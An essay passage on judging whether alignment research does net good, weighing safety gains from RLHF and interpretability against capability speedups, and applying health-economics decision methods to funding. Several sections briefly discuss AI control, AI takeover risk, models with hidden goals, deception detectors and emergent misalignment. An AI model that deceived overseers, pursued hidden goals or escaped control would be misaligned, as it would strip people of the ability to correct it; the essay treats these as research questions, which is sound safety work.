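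Christiano also thinks other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. When a commenter objected that his work must then have had no effect, he answered that doing things sooner matters. His answer fits the rule of discounting benefits and harms equally, because the benefits and harms of RLHF came at different times. Safety researchers could build on it as soon as it existed, but companies had little use for it until their language models were good enough to sell. By then, if he is right, they would have had it anyway.

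Researchers seem to have gained little from the head start. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work went badly with models like GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results in models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that suited small models.

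He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He thinks it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

How much a few days matter depends on how many people would have used them. If a field of 50 people loses three days, it loses about five months of one person's work, which is less than the nearly four years Christiano put in. A field of 1,000 people would lose more than eight years, so he would have had to be at least twice as productive as the average researcher to make up for it. The safety field was closer to 50 people when he started and has more than 1,000 now, and it may not lose the days his work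 took from it until dangerous systems are close.

### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he called its only substantial difference from GPT-3. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

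Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI built ChatGPT as an assistant for the public, while its earlier models were mainly for developers and much harder to try. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, but he thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He expected that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

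Christiano also suspected that Habryka was attributing too large an effect to one cause. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and better chips all affected investment too, and if each is credited with an effect this large, the total exceeds the amount by which investment could have varied. Habryka replied that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that it could easily have been 50% higher or lower. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to which products succeed. An effect of $10 billion is between 8% and 20% of that. Christiano added, in Habryka's favour, that only the variances of independent causes have to add up to the total, not their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

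Another commenter thought the investment figures were too high and guessed that the major companies would together spend about $50 billion. The exact total matters less because Christiano and Habryka eventually came close to agreeing about the money. Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he was happy to accept that ChatGPT might have raised it by $10 billion, or 2 to 5%.

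They still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive. Christiano estimated that an increase of this size would bring it forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for all the effects of releasing ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his estimates RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

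### What RLHF added to the models

Some of this dispute is about measured facts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using the training method later associated with ChatGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a second model that had learned to predict which outputs contractors would prefer.

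Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some examples. The most useful comparison for the dispute is with the version trained only to imitate good answers, since Christiano says imitation works nearly as well. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to that version 73% of the time, which is a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. However, a model that people prefer three times out of four won't necessarily attract three times as many customers. OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT to please contractors like these, although contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

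The contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. If training compute is roughly proportional to model size, RLHF had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of at least 100 by this measure. When effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, that gain equals about 16 months of progress. Yet the reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's original training.

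By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found almost no average change from RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of academic and professional exams. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, so by this measure the CEG is about 1 and the speedup about zero. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions. The score on one mathematics contest rose from 20% to 32% and the score on a microeconomics exam fell from 90% to 76.7%, but each had 30 questions or fewer.

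The two results are compatible because the exam prompts included worked examples, which showed the original model what to do. RLHF made the model's existing knowledge much easier to access. This supports Christiano's view that RLHF did little to increase the abilities that make AI dangerous and affected risk mainly by making AI more useful. It doesn't refute Habryka, because his argument is that usefulness attracts investment.

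The exam result also doesn't apply to every kind of reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning with mathematics problems instead of human ratings. The trained model was more likely to solve a problem both on a single attempt and at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that it could now solve problems that had been beyond it. Its scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics hardly changed. Christiano's colleagues had to build a lot of infrastructure to apply reinforcement learning to language models. Some of what they learned may have later helped developers train reasoning models, though, as with process supervision, nobody has measured how much.

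The thread makes two more comparisons between RLHF and imitation. OpenAI had released text-davinci-002, trained by supervised learning on highly rated outputs, and later text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. Habryka pointed instead to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, whose hostile behaviour he thought made it unviable as a product. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was guessing from outside the company, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Still, Sydney suggests why benchmarks might understate RLHF's commercial value, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries more about its worst answers than its average ones.

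### Which disagreement changes the sign

The next table uses the illustrative h of 0.10 percentage points of risk per month and ignores RLHF's other harms, so the break-even safety gain is h × t. Both values of B are invented.

| Speedup from RLHF | Where the figure comes from | Break-even safety gain | N if B = 0.10 | N if B = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Roughly Christiano's guess for his own work | 0.01 | +0.09 | +0.49 |
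| 4 weeks | Half of Habryka's lower figure for ChatGPT | 0.09 | +0.01 | +0.41 |
| 8 weeks | Half of Habryka's upper figure | 0.18 | −0.08 | +0.32 |
| 16 weeks | All of Habryka's upper figure | 0.37 | −0.27 | +0.13 |
| 6 months | A pessimistic illustration | 0.60 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

The rows measure different things. Christiano's figure of a few days covers one person's contribution, while Habryka's figure of weeks covers a product that many people built. Someone could accept both and conclude that Christiano's own work did good while RLHF as a whole did harm.

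If the safety gain is 0.10 points, RLHF's net effect turns negative when the speedup exceeds one month, which is inside the range that Habryka's figures imply. A speedup that long requires both that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by months and that RLHF deserves much of the credit. If RLHF deserves the credit but ChatGPT brought AGI forward by only two weeks, the speedup offsets at most 0.05 points of the gain. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 16 weeks but imitation would have done 90% as well commercially, only 11 days are attributable to RLHF, and they offset about 0.04 points. The net effect is positive in both cases.

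The $10 billion doesn't settle either point, even though it is the figure people remember from the exchange.

Christiano also argues that h is low, because holding back RLHF would have led to a more abrupt catch-up and most of the useful safety work will come late. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slower. If they cancelled 80% of it, h would be 0.02, and the loss from even six months of speedup would be only 0.12 points.

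### RLHF's safety value

All of these results depend on B, the number with the least evidence. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when it had to rely on a given text (21% versus 41%). It was about 25% less toxic than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say its greatest limitation may be its tendency to follow harmful instructions.

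OpenAI added training on refusals for GPT-4, which complied with disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Comparisons of GPT-4 before and after its final training do, and the results are mixed. The model became much better at avoiding common misconceptions, but its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely.

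Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people now work on RLHF's successors, which it groups under "iterative alignment", or repeatedly adjusting models to improve their outputs. It also lists the assumptions that must hold for this to keep working as AI becomes more capable. For example, models must not develop hidden goals of their own, and training them to do what people want must also stop them from doing what people don't want. Fewer toxic answers from GPT-4 can't show whether those assumptions will hold for much more capable systems. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much RLHF has reduced catastrophic risk.

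Critics say RLHF hides problems. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, and that if RLHF didn't exist, companies would have used cruder fixes instead of looking for deeper ones. If he is right, problems would have been hidden in the do-nothing baseline too, so this harm shouldn't count against RLHF.

### From induction heads to new architectures

The best-known example of a capability spillover from interpretability starts with research on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", a 2022 paper from Anthropic, argued that they are important for a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

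Language models normally use attention, which compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models pass a running summary along the text instead, so the work grows much more slowly, but they were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used two small tests to find out why. The first tests what an induction head does. The model receives a special symbol followed by a letter, and must give the same letter when the symbol appears again. In the second, associative recall, the model receives several pairs, such as "a 2" and "c 4", and must then give what goes with "a".

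| Two-layer model | Induction head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (their new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The researchers designed H3 to pass these tests, and it also did better on real text. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the episode, quotes them as saying that Anthropic's paper inspired their analysis of how attention solves associative recall. The developers of Hyena, a later design that built on H3, thanked the same Anthropic researchers, among others, for inspiration.

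The post's author doubted that H3 or Hyena would shorten AI timelines much. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, replied that he knew of other cases in which developers had credited interpretability for an advance, but none in which the advance had improved the leading models. He thought most clever changes to a network's structure stop helping once the network is large enough. But he cautioned that because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence about the next case, and a single success could have a very large effect.

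This line of research has continued. *Zoology* (2023), a study of how well efficient language models recall earlier text, cites H3, Hyena and the induction heads paper. Mamba, a 2023 architecture by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, also builds on ideas from H3, and in 2025 IBM released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Ideas from H3 have therefore reached commercial products, but there is no public evidence that they have improved the most capable models. This lack of evidence offers limited reassurance, because leading developers keep their designs secret. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model but gave no further details of its architecture, citing competition and safety.

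Chan's reply also depends on what counts as interpretability. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that studying how attention works inside models has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". His examples include attention sinks, which are words that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. He accepts that much of this work was informal and unlike most interpretability research. An evaluator of an alignment agenda would have to work out how much of this work came from safety researchers, and how much engineers would have found anyway while trying to fix their models.

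### Whether to publish

H3 was one reason Chan and another safety researcher, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote a proposal in 2023 for deciding what interpretability research to publish. They describe three ways this research could speed up capabilities. A finding might improve models directly, inspire someone else's design, as induction heads did, or give developers better tools for debugging. They suspect that the better interpretability gets, the more it will help with both safety and capabilities.

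They propose releasing work in stages. Researchers would first send risky findings to a few trusted people. Safer work could go on a forum where many readers care about alignment, then on a public preprint server, and finally to a major conference, which has the most readers but also the most people who only want better models. They see the most risk in basic discoveries about how networks work, less in methods for detecting particular behaviour, and very little in further examples of known phenomena. Nobody can take back a published idea, so they recommend caution by default, but they tell beginners not to worry about their first projects.

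The net effect of private circulation can also be compared with those of publishing and doing nothing. In this invented example, private circulation keeps 60% of a finding's safety gain and 10% of its speedup. Both findings have a B of 0.05 points, and h is 0.10 points per month.

| Finding | Speedup if published | N if published | N if private | N if nobody does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic discovery | 0.7 months | −0.020 | +0.023 | 0 |
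| Detection method | 0.05 months | +0.045 | +0.030 | 0 |

Secrecy reverses the sign of the basic discovery's net effect and loses a third of the detection method's value. It also works only if nobody leaks the finding. Neel Nanda, who commented on the proposal, thinks that what researchers work on matters more than where they publish it. He argues that if making a finding public would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else.

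Nate Soares wants interpretability researchers to prepare for secrecy before they need it. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guesses that they are not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that keeping research private now would slow the field's growth. But he expects that if interpretability ever becomes good enough to matter, it will seriously advance capabilities before it makes AI safe. He would like researchers in different organisations to share their work freely with each other and promise not to use it to advance capabilities.

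A commenter on his post thinks this underestimates the harm of secrecy, because interpretability tools, like cars and software libraries, get better when thousands of people use them and complain about them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where anyone can easily look inside a model. If h is 0.10 points per month, that trade reduces risk overall only if the tools remove more than 0.6 points of risk.

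The lack of harm so far is inconclusive. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that a few findings probably account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about whether publishing a major one would be safe. For example, if one paper in fifty led to a large capability advance, there would still be a two-thirds chance that none of twenty published papers did.

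### Whether interpretability has made AI safer

Some commenters on H3 thought the debate was ignoring how much interpretability helps alignment. One pointed out that interpretability had done as little for alignment as for capabilities, and that many more papers had tried to use it for capabilities. They expect capabilities to benefit more because they are easier to improve and more people work on them. Another commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve capabilities may hardly help developers who already have many, while a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable if there are no others.

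Interpretability research had produced a few safety methods by then. Researchers had found that they could make a model more truthful, or change its behaviour in other ways, by adding certain numbers to its internal activations while it ran.

The results since then are mixed. Arb Research lists a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team described negative results for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features in the hope that people can understand each one. The team tested whether these features helped to detect harmful requests, found that a much simpler method did better, and gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It later set out a more "pragmatic" approach to interpretability. Some of its members also wrote that deception detectors are hard to test, because testing them requires examples in which the model is known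 to have been deceptive.

OpenAI's researchers had more success with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave on one narrow task starts to misbehave in general. They found internal features that control it, a practical use of interpretability on a real safety problem. Developers can also find this kind of misbehaviour by testing what a model does.

### What is missing in each case

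There is plenty of data on how RLHF changes models, but very little on what would have happened without it. Researchers could still compare RLHF with imitation on the same model, testing the worst answers as well as the average ones. This would narrow the dispute over how much credit RLHF deserves for ChatGPT, but nobody can now test how investors would have reacted to a slightly worse chatbot in 2022.

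The effects of interpretability have been too small to measure. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that its value for safety and for capabilities will grow together, B and t might both double when the field becomes twice as good. Then B − h × t would double too, so success would magnify the agenda's net effect without changing whether it was good or harmful. Soares expects the capability advances to come first, in which case the agenda could do harm for years before it did any good. We can't tell from induction heads which view is right, because neither the architectures they inspired nor the safety methods that interpretability has produced have had much effect on the most capable models, as far as outsiders can tell.

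## Deciding whether to fund an agenda when its sign is uncertain

The estimates of RLHF's net effect range from well above zero to well below it, and a funder considering a similar agenda today would still have to decide whether to fund it. Health economists often face this problem with treatments that may turn out to be useless or harmful.

### Drawing values for every input

In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, the analyst specifies which values each uncertain input could take and how likely each value is. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the net benefit of every option, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then reports each option's average net benefit and the share of repetitions in which it had the highest net benefit.

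For an alignment agenda, the inputs would be B, h, t and H. The analyst has to sample related inputs jointly, because the formula multiplies h by t. Suppose B is 0.08 points and H is 0.02, h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 points per month, and t is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 months. If h and t are unrelated, the average net effect is +0.010 points. If they are always high together, it is −0.005, and if one is always high when the other is low, it is +0.025. h and t could well move in opposite directions, because faster AI progress lowers t but may raise h.

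The share of draws in which an option is best can be a poor guide to its value. *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty* (Bilcke and Beutels, 2022) shows this with four equally likely draws for an existing treatment and two new ones, A and B. The figures are net benefits in euros relative to the existing treatment.

| Draw | Existing treatment | A | B | Best option |
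|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −38,400 | −38,500 | Existing |
| 2 | 0 | 1,950 | 1,900 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 2,300 | 36,200 | B |
| 4 | 0 | 28,200 | 1,700 | A |
| Average | 0 | −1,488 | 325 | B |

A is the best option in half the draws, but it is worse than the existing treatment on average because its loss in draw 1 outweighs all its gains. B is the best option in only one draw but has the highest average.

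The same thing happened in a real evaluation of typhoid vaccination in Nepal. When averting a DALY was valued at $250, having no vaccination programme was the best option in 70.6% of 2,000 draws. Routine vaccination with a catch-up campaign for children up to age five was best in only 7.25%, but it had the highest average net benefit. Having no programme cost more than $58 million on average in the draws where it was a mistake. Choosing the campaign was a mistake much more often, but it cost only $15.8 million on average in those draws.

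An alignment agenda could have the opposite pattern, with a small benefit in most draws and a large harm in a few. In another invented example, B is 0.05 points, h is 0.10 points per month and H is 0.02 points. The agenda has an 80% chance of speeding up AI by 0.1 months and a 20% chance of speeding it up by two months. It beats doing nothing in four draws out of five, but its average net effect is −0.018 points.

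### Averages and statistical significance

*The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argues that decision-makers should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. A blog post about the paper, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, explains that if a treatment's average effect is positive but not significant, rejecting it deprives patients of the benefit they could have expected.

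A significance test also favours whichever option people call current practice. If a funder required proof before changing anything, a funded agenda would keep its grant until someone proved the agenda did harm, while an identical new agenda would get nothing until someone proved it did good.

A hypothetical agenda with a 55% chance of a net effect of +4 and a 45% chance of −4 is worth +0.4 on average (0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 4), ignoring its cost. Such an agenda would not pass any significance test, but funding it is better on average than doing nothing. If the chances were 51% and 49%, which Karnofsky thought too optimistic for a single project, it would be worth only +0.08.

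Claxton's argument depends on the assumption, stated in the blog post, that "this decision cannot be deferred". The post later adds that decision-makers can always keep their money and wait for more evidence. Most funders of alignment research can wait, so they also need to know what the evidence would be worth.

### What knowing the sign is worth

If the funder could learn for certain whether the agenda was good, it would fund the agenda only if it was. That policy has an expected value of 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 0 = 2.2. Without the information, funding the agenda has an expected value of 0.4, so the information is worth 1.8. Economists call this the expected value of perfect information.

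No real study is perfect. If a study was right 80% of the time, the funder could expect 1.4 by acting on its result, so the study would be worth 1.0. A study that was right 60% of the time would be worth 0.2. One that was right 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a bad result would only lower the odds that the agenda does good to 50/50, and the funder would have no reason to change its decision.

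The value of perfect information is therefore an upper limit on what research is worth. In the Nepal example it was $14.6 million, and Bilcke and Beutels stress that a study that costs less than this isn't necessarily worthwhile. They also calculated the value of learning each input separately, which was highest, at about $10 million, for the chance that a typhoid patient needs hospital treatment. Even a very uncertain input is worth nothing to learn if it couldn't change the decision.

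The placeholder values in Rethink Priorities' model give a large AI misalignment project about a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. If the benefit and harm were equally large, knowing the sign in advance would increase the project's expected value by about three quarters.

Information can be worth far more to a funder with many grants. Suppose a funder supports 100 agendas like the one above. Their expected total is +40, and if their signs are independent, the total has about an 82% chance of being positive. But the answer to one question, such as whether faster AI progress raises or lowers risk, might determine all 100 signs. The expected total would still be +40, but the chance of a positive total would fall to 55%. Learning the answer would be worth 180.

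### When harm cannot be undone

Suppose the agenda would run for two years and have half its effect in each. A free, perfectly accurate and harmless study would show after one year whether the agenda does good or harm. The next table compares a situation where the agenda's effects stop when its funding stops with one where publishing the first year's findings is enough to cause the full effect, good or bad. In both situations, starting a year late halves the benefit.

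| Choice | Effects stop with funding | Effects can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Fund both years without a study | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fund now and study at the same time | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Study first, then fund if the sign is positive | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

If the funder can stop the agenda's effects, it should fund the agenda now and study it along the way. If it can't, it should wait if a late start would preserve more than 18% of the benefit, even though funding the agenda now has a positive expected value.

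*A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about costs that a health system can't recover. It argues that it can be right to restrict a treatment with a positive expected net benefit to research studies, or even reject it for now. This doesn't contradict Claxton's earlier argument, because the decision is still based on the average, but the options now include waiting.

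An alignment agenda's most serious harms may be irreversible, since nobody can take back a published idea. But delaying funding for a year to study the agenda can also do irreversible harm. If developers deploy a dangerous system during that year, a safety method that arrives afterwards may be useless.

### Stochastic dominance

A cautious funder might want an agenda that is better than doing nothing regardless of the funder's attitude to risk. An agenda meets this standard if it stochastically dominates doing nothing, which means it is at least as likely to reach any given level of success and more likely to reach at least one.

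Doing nothing has a net effect of zero, so an agenda can dominate it only if the agenda has no chance of doing net harm. An agenda with a 99% chance of +4 and a 1% chance of −4 would fail this test. Restricting the test to people who dislike risk doesn't make it easier to pass, because someone who disliked risk enough would refuse even that gamble. Few alignment agendas could pass, apart from those that add nothing to capabilities and do no other harm.

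The result changes if the funder looks at catastrophes instead of net effects. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the agenda, and the ±4 are percentage points. With the agenda, the risk is 6% in the good case and 14% in the bad one, so the overall risk falls from 10% to 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 14, or 9.6%. Since a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, this lower risk means the agenda now dominates doing nothing, as would any agenda with a positive average net effect.

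A funder that still refuses the agenda must care about something besides whether the catastrophe happens, such as not helping to cause it. Attitudes to risk can also matter a lot in practice, as they did for Rethink Priorities' placeholder project.

### When no single probability is justified

The calculation of 9.6% treats the 55% as known. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can justify such a number for actions with effects far into the future.

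In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. A drive to work might change who meets whom, and so who exists centuries from now, but there is no particular reason to expect this to make the world better or worse. She thinks it is reasonable to treat the unknown effects as balanced in such simple cases. In complex cases, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Alignment agendas seem to be complex cases. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is more serious than Greaves believes.

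DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that people haven't thought of many possible consequences. He thinks any single probability would be arbitrary, so he uses a range and counts one option as better only if it has a higher expected value throughout the range. If the chance that the invented agenda does good could reasonably be anything from 40% to 70%, its expected value is anywhere from −0.8 to +1.6. By his rule, the agenda is then neither better than, worse than, nor as good as doing nothing.

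His example is AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from causing disasters even if they are misaligned. In one pair of deliberately arbitrary estimates, control makes an AI takeover 2 percentage points less likely and a future run by benevolent people 1 point more likely. He values a future run by AI at 0.7. Control then has a net value of +0.0058 if the future run by benevolent people is worth 2.0, but −0.0122 if it is worth only 0.2.

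That disagreement doesn't affect N, which counts an AI takeover as a catastrophe however the AI's future turns out. But his other problem still applies to N. He thinks control could lower the chance of a takeover by as much as 2 points or raise it by as much as 1, since it might speed up capabilities or make companies complacent.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill write that no reasonable set of probabilities would make work on AI risk nearly worthless. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work can backfire. Others say that effects nobody has thought of should cancel out. In *Cluelessness*, a summary of the debate, DiGiovanni (2026) answers that each newly discovered effect is evidence about the ones still undiscovered, so there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly. He answers the objection that people have to choose something by saying that being forced to choose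 isn't a reason for either choice.

A competition in August 2026 drew 76 essays on his argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the winner, Elliott Thornley, showed that even DiGiovanni's approach can rule some options out. Suppose a funder could half-fund the invented agenda, for half the effect minus 0.1 in overheads. Neither full funding nor declining is better than half-funding across the whole range from 40% to 70%. But tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value 0.1 higher than half-funding at every probability, just as a mixture of treatments can beat a single treatment in extended dominance. This rules out half-funding but doesn't settle whether to fund the agenda fully or decline.

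Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a single extreme estimate can change the result of DiGiovanni's rule. He suggested measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, a range from −0.8 to +1.6 scores 0.33 and one from −0.1 to +1.6 scores 0.88, whereas DiGiovanni's rule treats the two alike. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the idea but doubted that anyone could say where such ranges begin and end.

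The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence of how good the replies were, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and credits Clifton with key points in his argument.

DiGiovanni accepts intuitive comparisons when people understand the mechanisms involved and have succeeded in similar cases before. An estimate of how much a training method improves a model's mathematics comes much closer to this standard than an estimate of the method's effect on the next thousand years. An evaluator can therefore take his objection seriously and still measure the measurable parts of N. But if the sign of N changes within the range of reasonable estimates, the evaluator should report that range, not just an average.

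### Inaction and precaution

Under expected value, doing nothing has no special status. Declining a good agenda loses 4 units, the same as funding a bad one. DiGiovanni's argument also gives no more reason to decline than to fund.

A precautionary rule would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, at least where the harm could be severe and permanent. For example, a funder might decline any agenda with more than a 10% chance of doing net harm. This would exclude the agenda with 55/45 odds, but also one with an 85% chance of +4 and a 15% chance of −4, which is worth +2.8 on average. Under a stricter version, the funder would judge each option by its worst outcome, and so reject every agenda that could do net harm. If "outcome" meant the state of the world instead of the agenda's effect, the funder would have no basis for choosing between funding and not funding, because a catastrophe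 is possible either way.

Precaution makes more sense when many funders can act independently. Suppose an agenda is harmful, but each of ten funders has a 20% chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic funder determines whether the agenda gets funded, so a funder considering an agenda that others have refused should find out why.

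### Four choices for a funder

Claxton and colleagues describe four choices for health systems: approve a treatment, approve it while research continues, allow it only in research, or reject it. A funder of alignment research can similarly fund an agenda, fund it with limits on publication, fund it only as a study, or decline. The funder could combine any of these with further measurement.

The best choice depends partly on where the harm would come from. Suppose the invented agenda has a safety gain of 5 and does either 1 or 9 units of harm, so its net effect is still +4 or −4. Suppose also that limits on publication preserve 60% of the gain. They prevent 90% of the harm if it comes from published findings that speed up capabilities, but none of it if it comes from false confidence among the developers who still receive the results. The figures for a study are based on the same assumptions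 as before, that the study is accurate and harmless and that the delay halves the benefit.

| Choice | Harm comes from published findings | Harm comes from false confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fund with limits on publication | 2.5 | −1.6 |
| Fund only as a study | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy is the best choice in one column and the worst in the other, so a funder that doesn't know where the harm would come from may prefer a study. The study's advantage shrinks if it is inaccurate or slow.

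Claxton and colleagues would restrict a treatment to research when the evidence is worth waiting for and approval would prevent anyone from collecting it. Randomised trials, for example, can become impractical once every patient can get the treatment. Publishing an alignment method creates the same difficulty. But some side effects appear only when a treatment is in wide use. In that case, Claxton and colleagues would approve even a treatment with a negative expected value, if the evidence was worth more than the expected loss. That is hard to justify for an agenda that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

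They also recommend asking which uncertainties will resolve by themselves, and whether research results would arrive in time to matter. A two-year study of today's models may be out of date by the time it is finished. But waiting a few months could be worthwhile if a competitor is about to publish the same capability advance, since the agenda's own spillover would then matter much less.

A drug company can often win approval by lowering its price. But Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) point out in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* that if a treatment could do harm, it may be right to reject it even at a price of zero. Likewise, it may be right to reject an alignment agenda that could do harm, even if it cost nothing.

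The 2011 report also warns against approving a treatment on the condition that its manufacturer does more research. England's drug appraisal body, NICE, couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw a treatment from patients just because the manufacturer had failed to do the research. An alignment funder can more easily stop paying, but that won't undo the effects of what the team has already published. The funder would therefore need to agree on any publication limits before the work begins, and see the results of any study before paying for the rest of the agenda.

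## Studies that could establish the sign

No single study can measure every term in N = B − h × t − H, and none of the six designs in the table measures h. For each design, the table lists the terms it would help estimate and the results that would count for or against an agenda.

| Study | Terms | Counts for the agenda | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train copies of a model with and without the method | B, t, part of H | The model is safer and no more capable | It is more capable and hardly safer |
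| Delay publication at random | t, part of B | Capabilities researchers use published and delayed findings equally | They use published findings much more |
| Compare developers before and after some adopt the method | B, H | Adopters' failures fall by more than other developers' | Adopters release riskier systems or drop other safeguards |
| Trace citations, code and staff | B, t | Most trails lead to safeguards | Most trails lead to better training methods |
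| Ask developers about release decisions | B, H | A warning led to a fix or a delay | Good news led to an earlier release |
| Score forecasts later | Any term with visible consequences | Accurate forecasters expect more safety uses | They expect more capabilities uses |

### Testing copies of a model

Chen and colleagues' experiments with automated researchers, which Anthropic published, show that comparing copies of a model is practical. Researchers should decide in advance which scores count as safety. *Position* points out that some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does what people ask. By that definition, a method that only made a model more competent would seem to have a large B.

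The same design can measure part of H. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from an AI model, beyond what conventional tools allow. To apply this to an alignment method, researchers could give three groups of people a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. One group would have only conventional tools, another would also have the original model, and the third would have the model trained with the method. Suppose 20%, 25% and 35% of the people in these groups succeed, respectively. The uplift is 5 percentage points from the original model and 15 from the trained one, so the method adds 10. Researchers would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

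These experiments can't show whether companies would adopt the method, or take more risks if they did. They also don't measure any spillover from other people building on the idea.

### What trials of openness have found

Researchers can measure how ideas spread by varying who gets to see them. Most studies of openness only compare papers that authors chose to share with papers they didn't. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) found 26% more citations for open-access papers, after adjusting for age, length, number of authors and grant support. *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations* (2025) found 22.6% more citations in French data for papers with preprints. But authors may be more willing to share their best work, which would attract more citations anyway.

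Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* by randomly choosing 247 of 1,619 articles in 11 physiology journals to make free. The rest required a subscription. Readers downloaded the full text of the free articles 89% more often, but within a year other papers had cited 59% of the free articles and 63% of the rest. The estimated effect of free access was 5% fewer citations, with a 95% interval from 19% fewer to 10% more.

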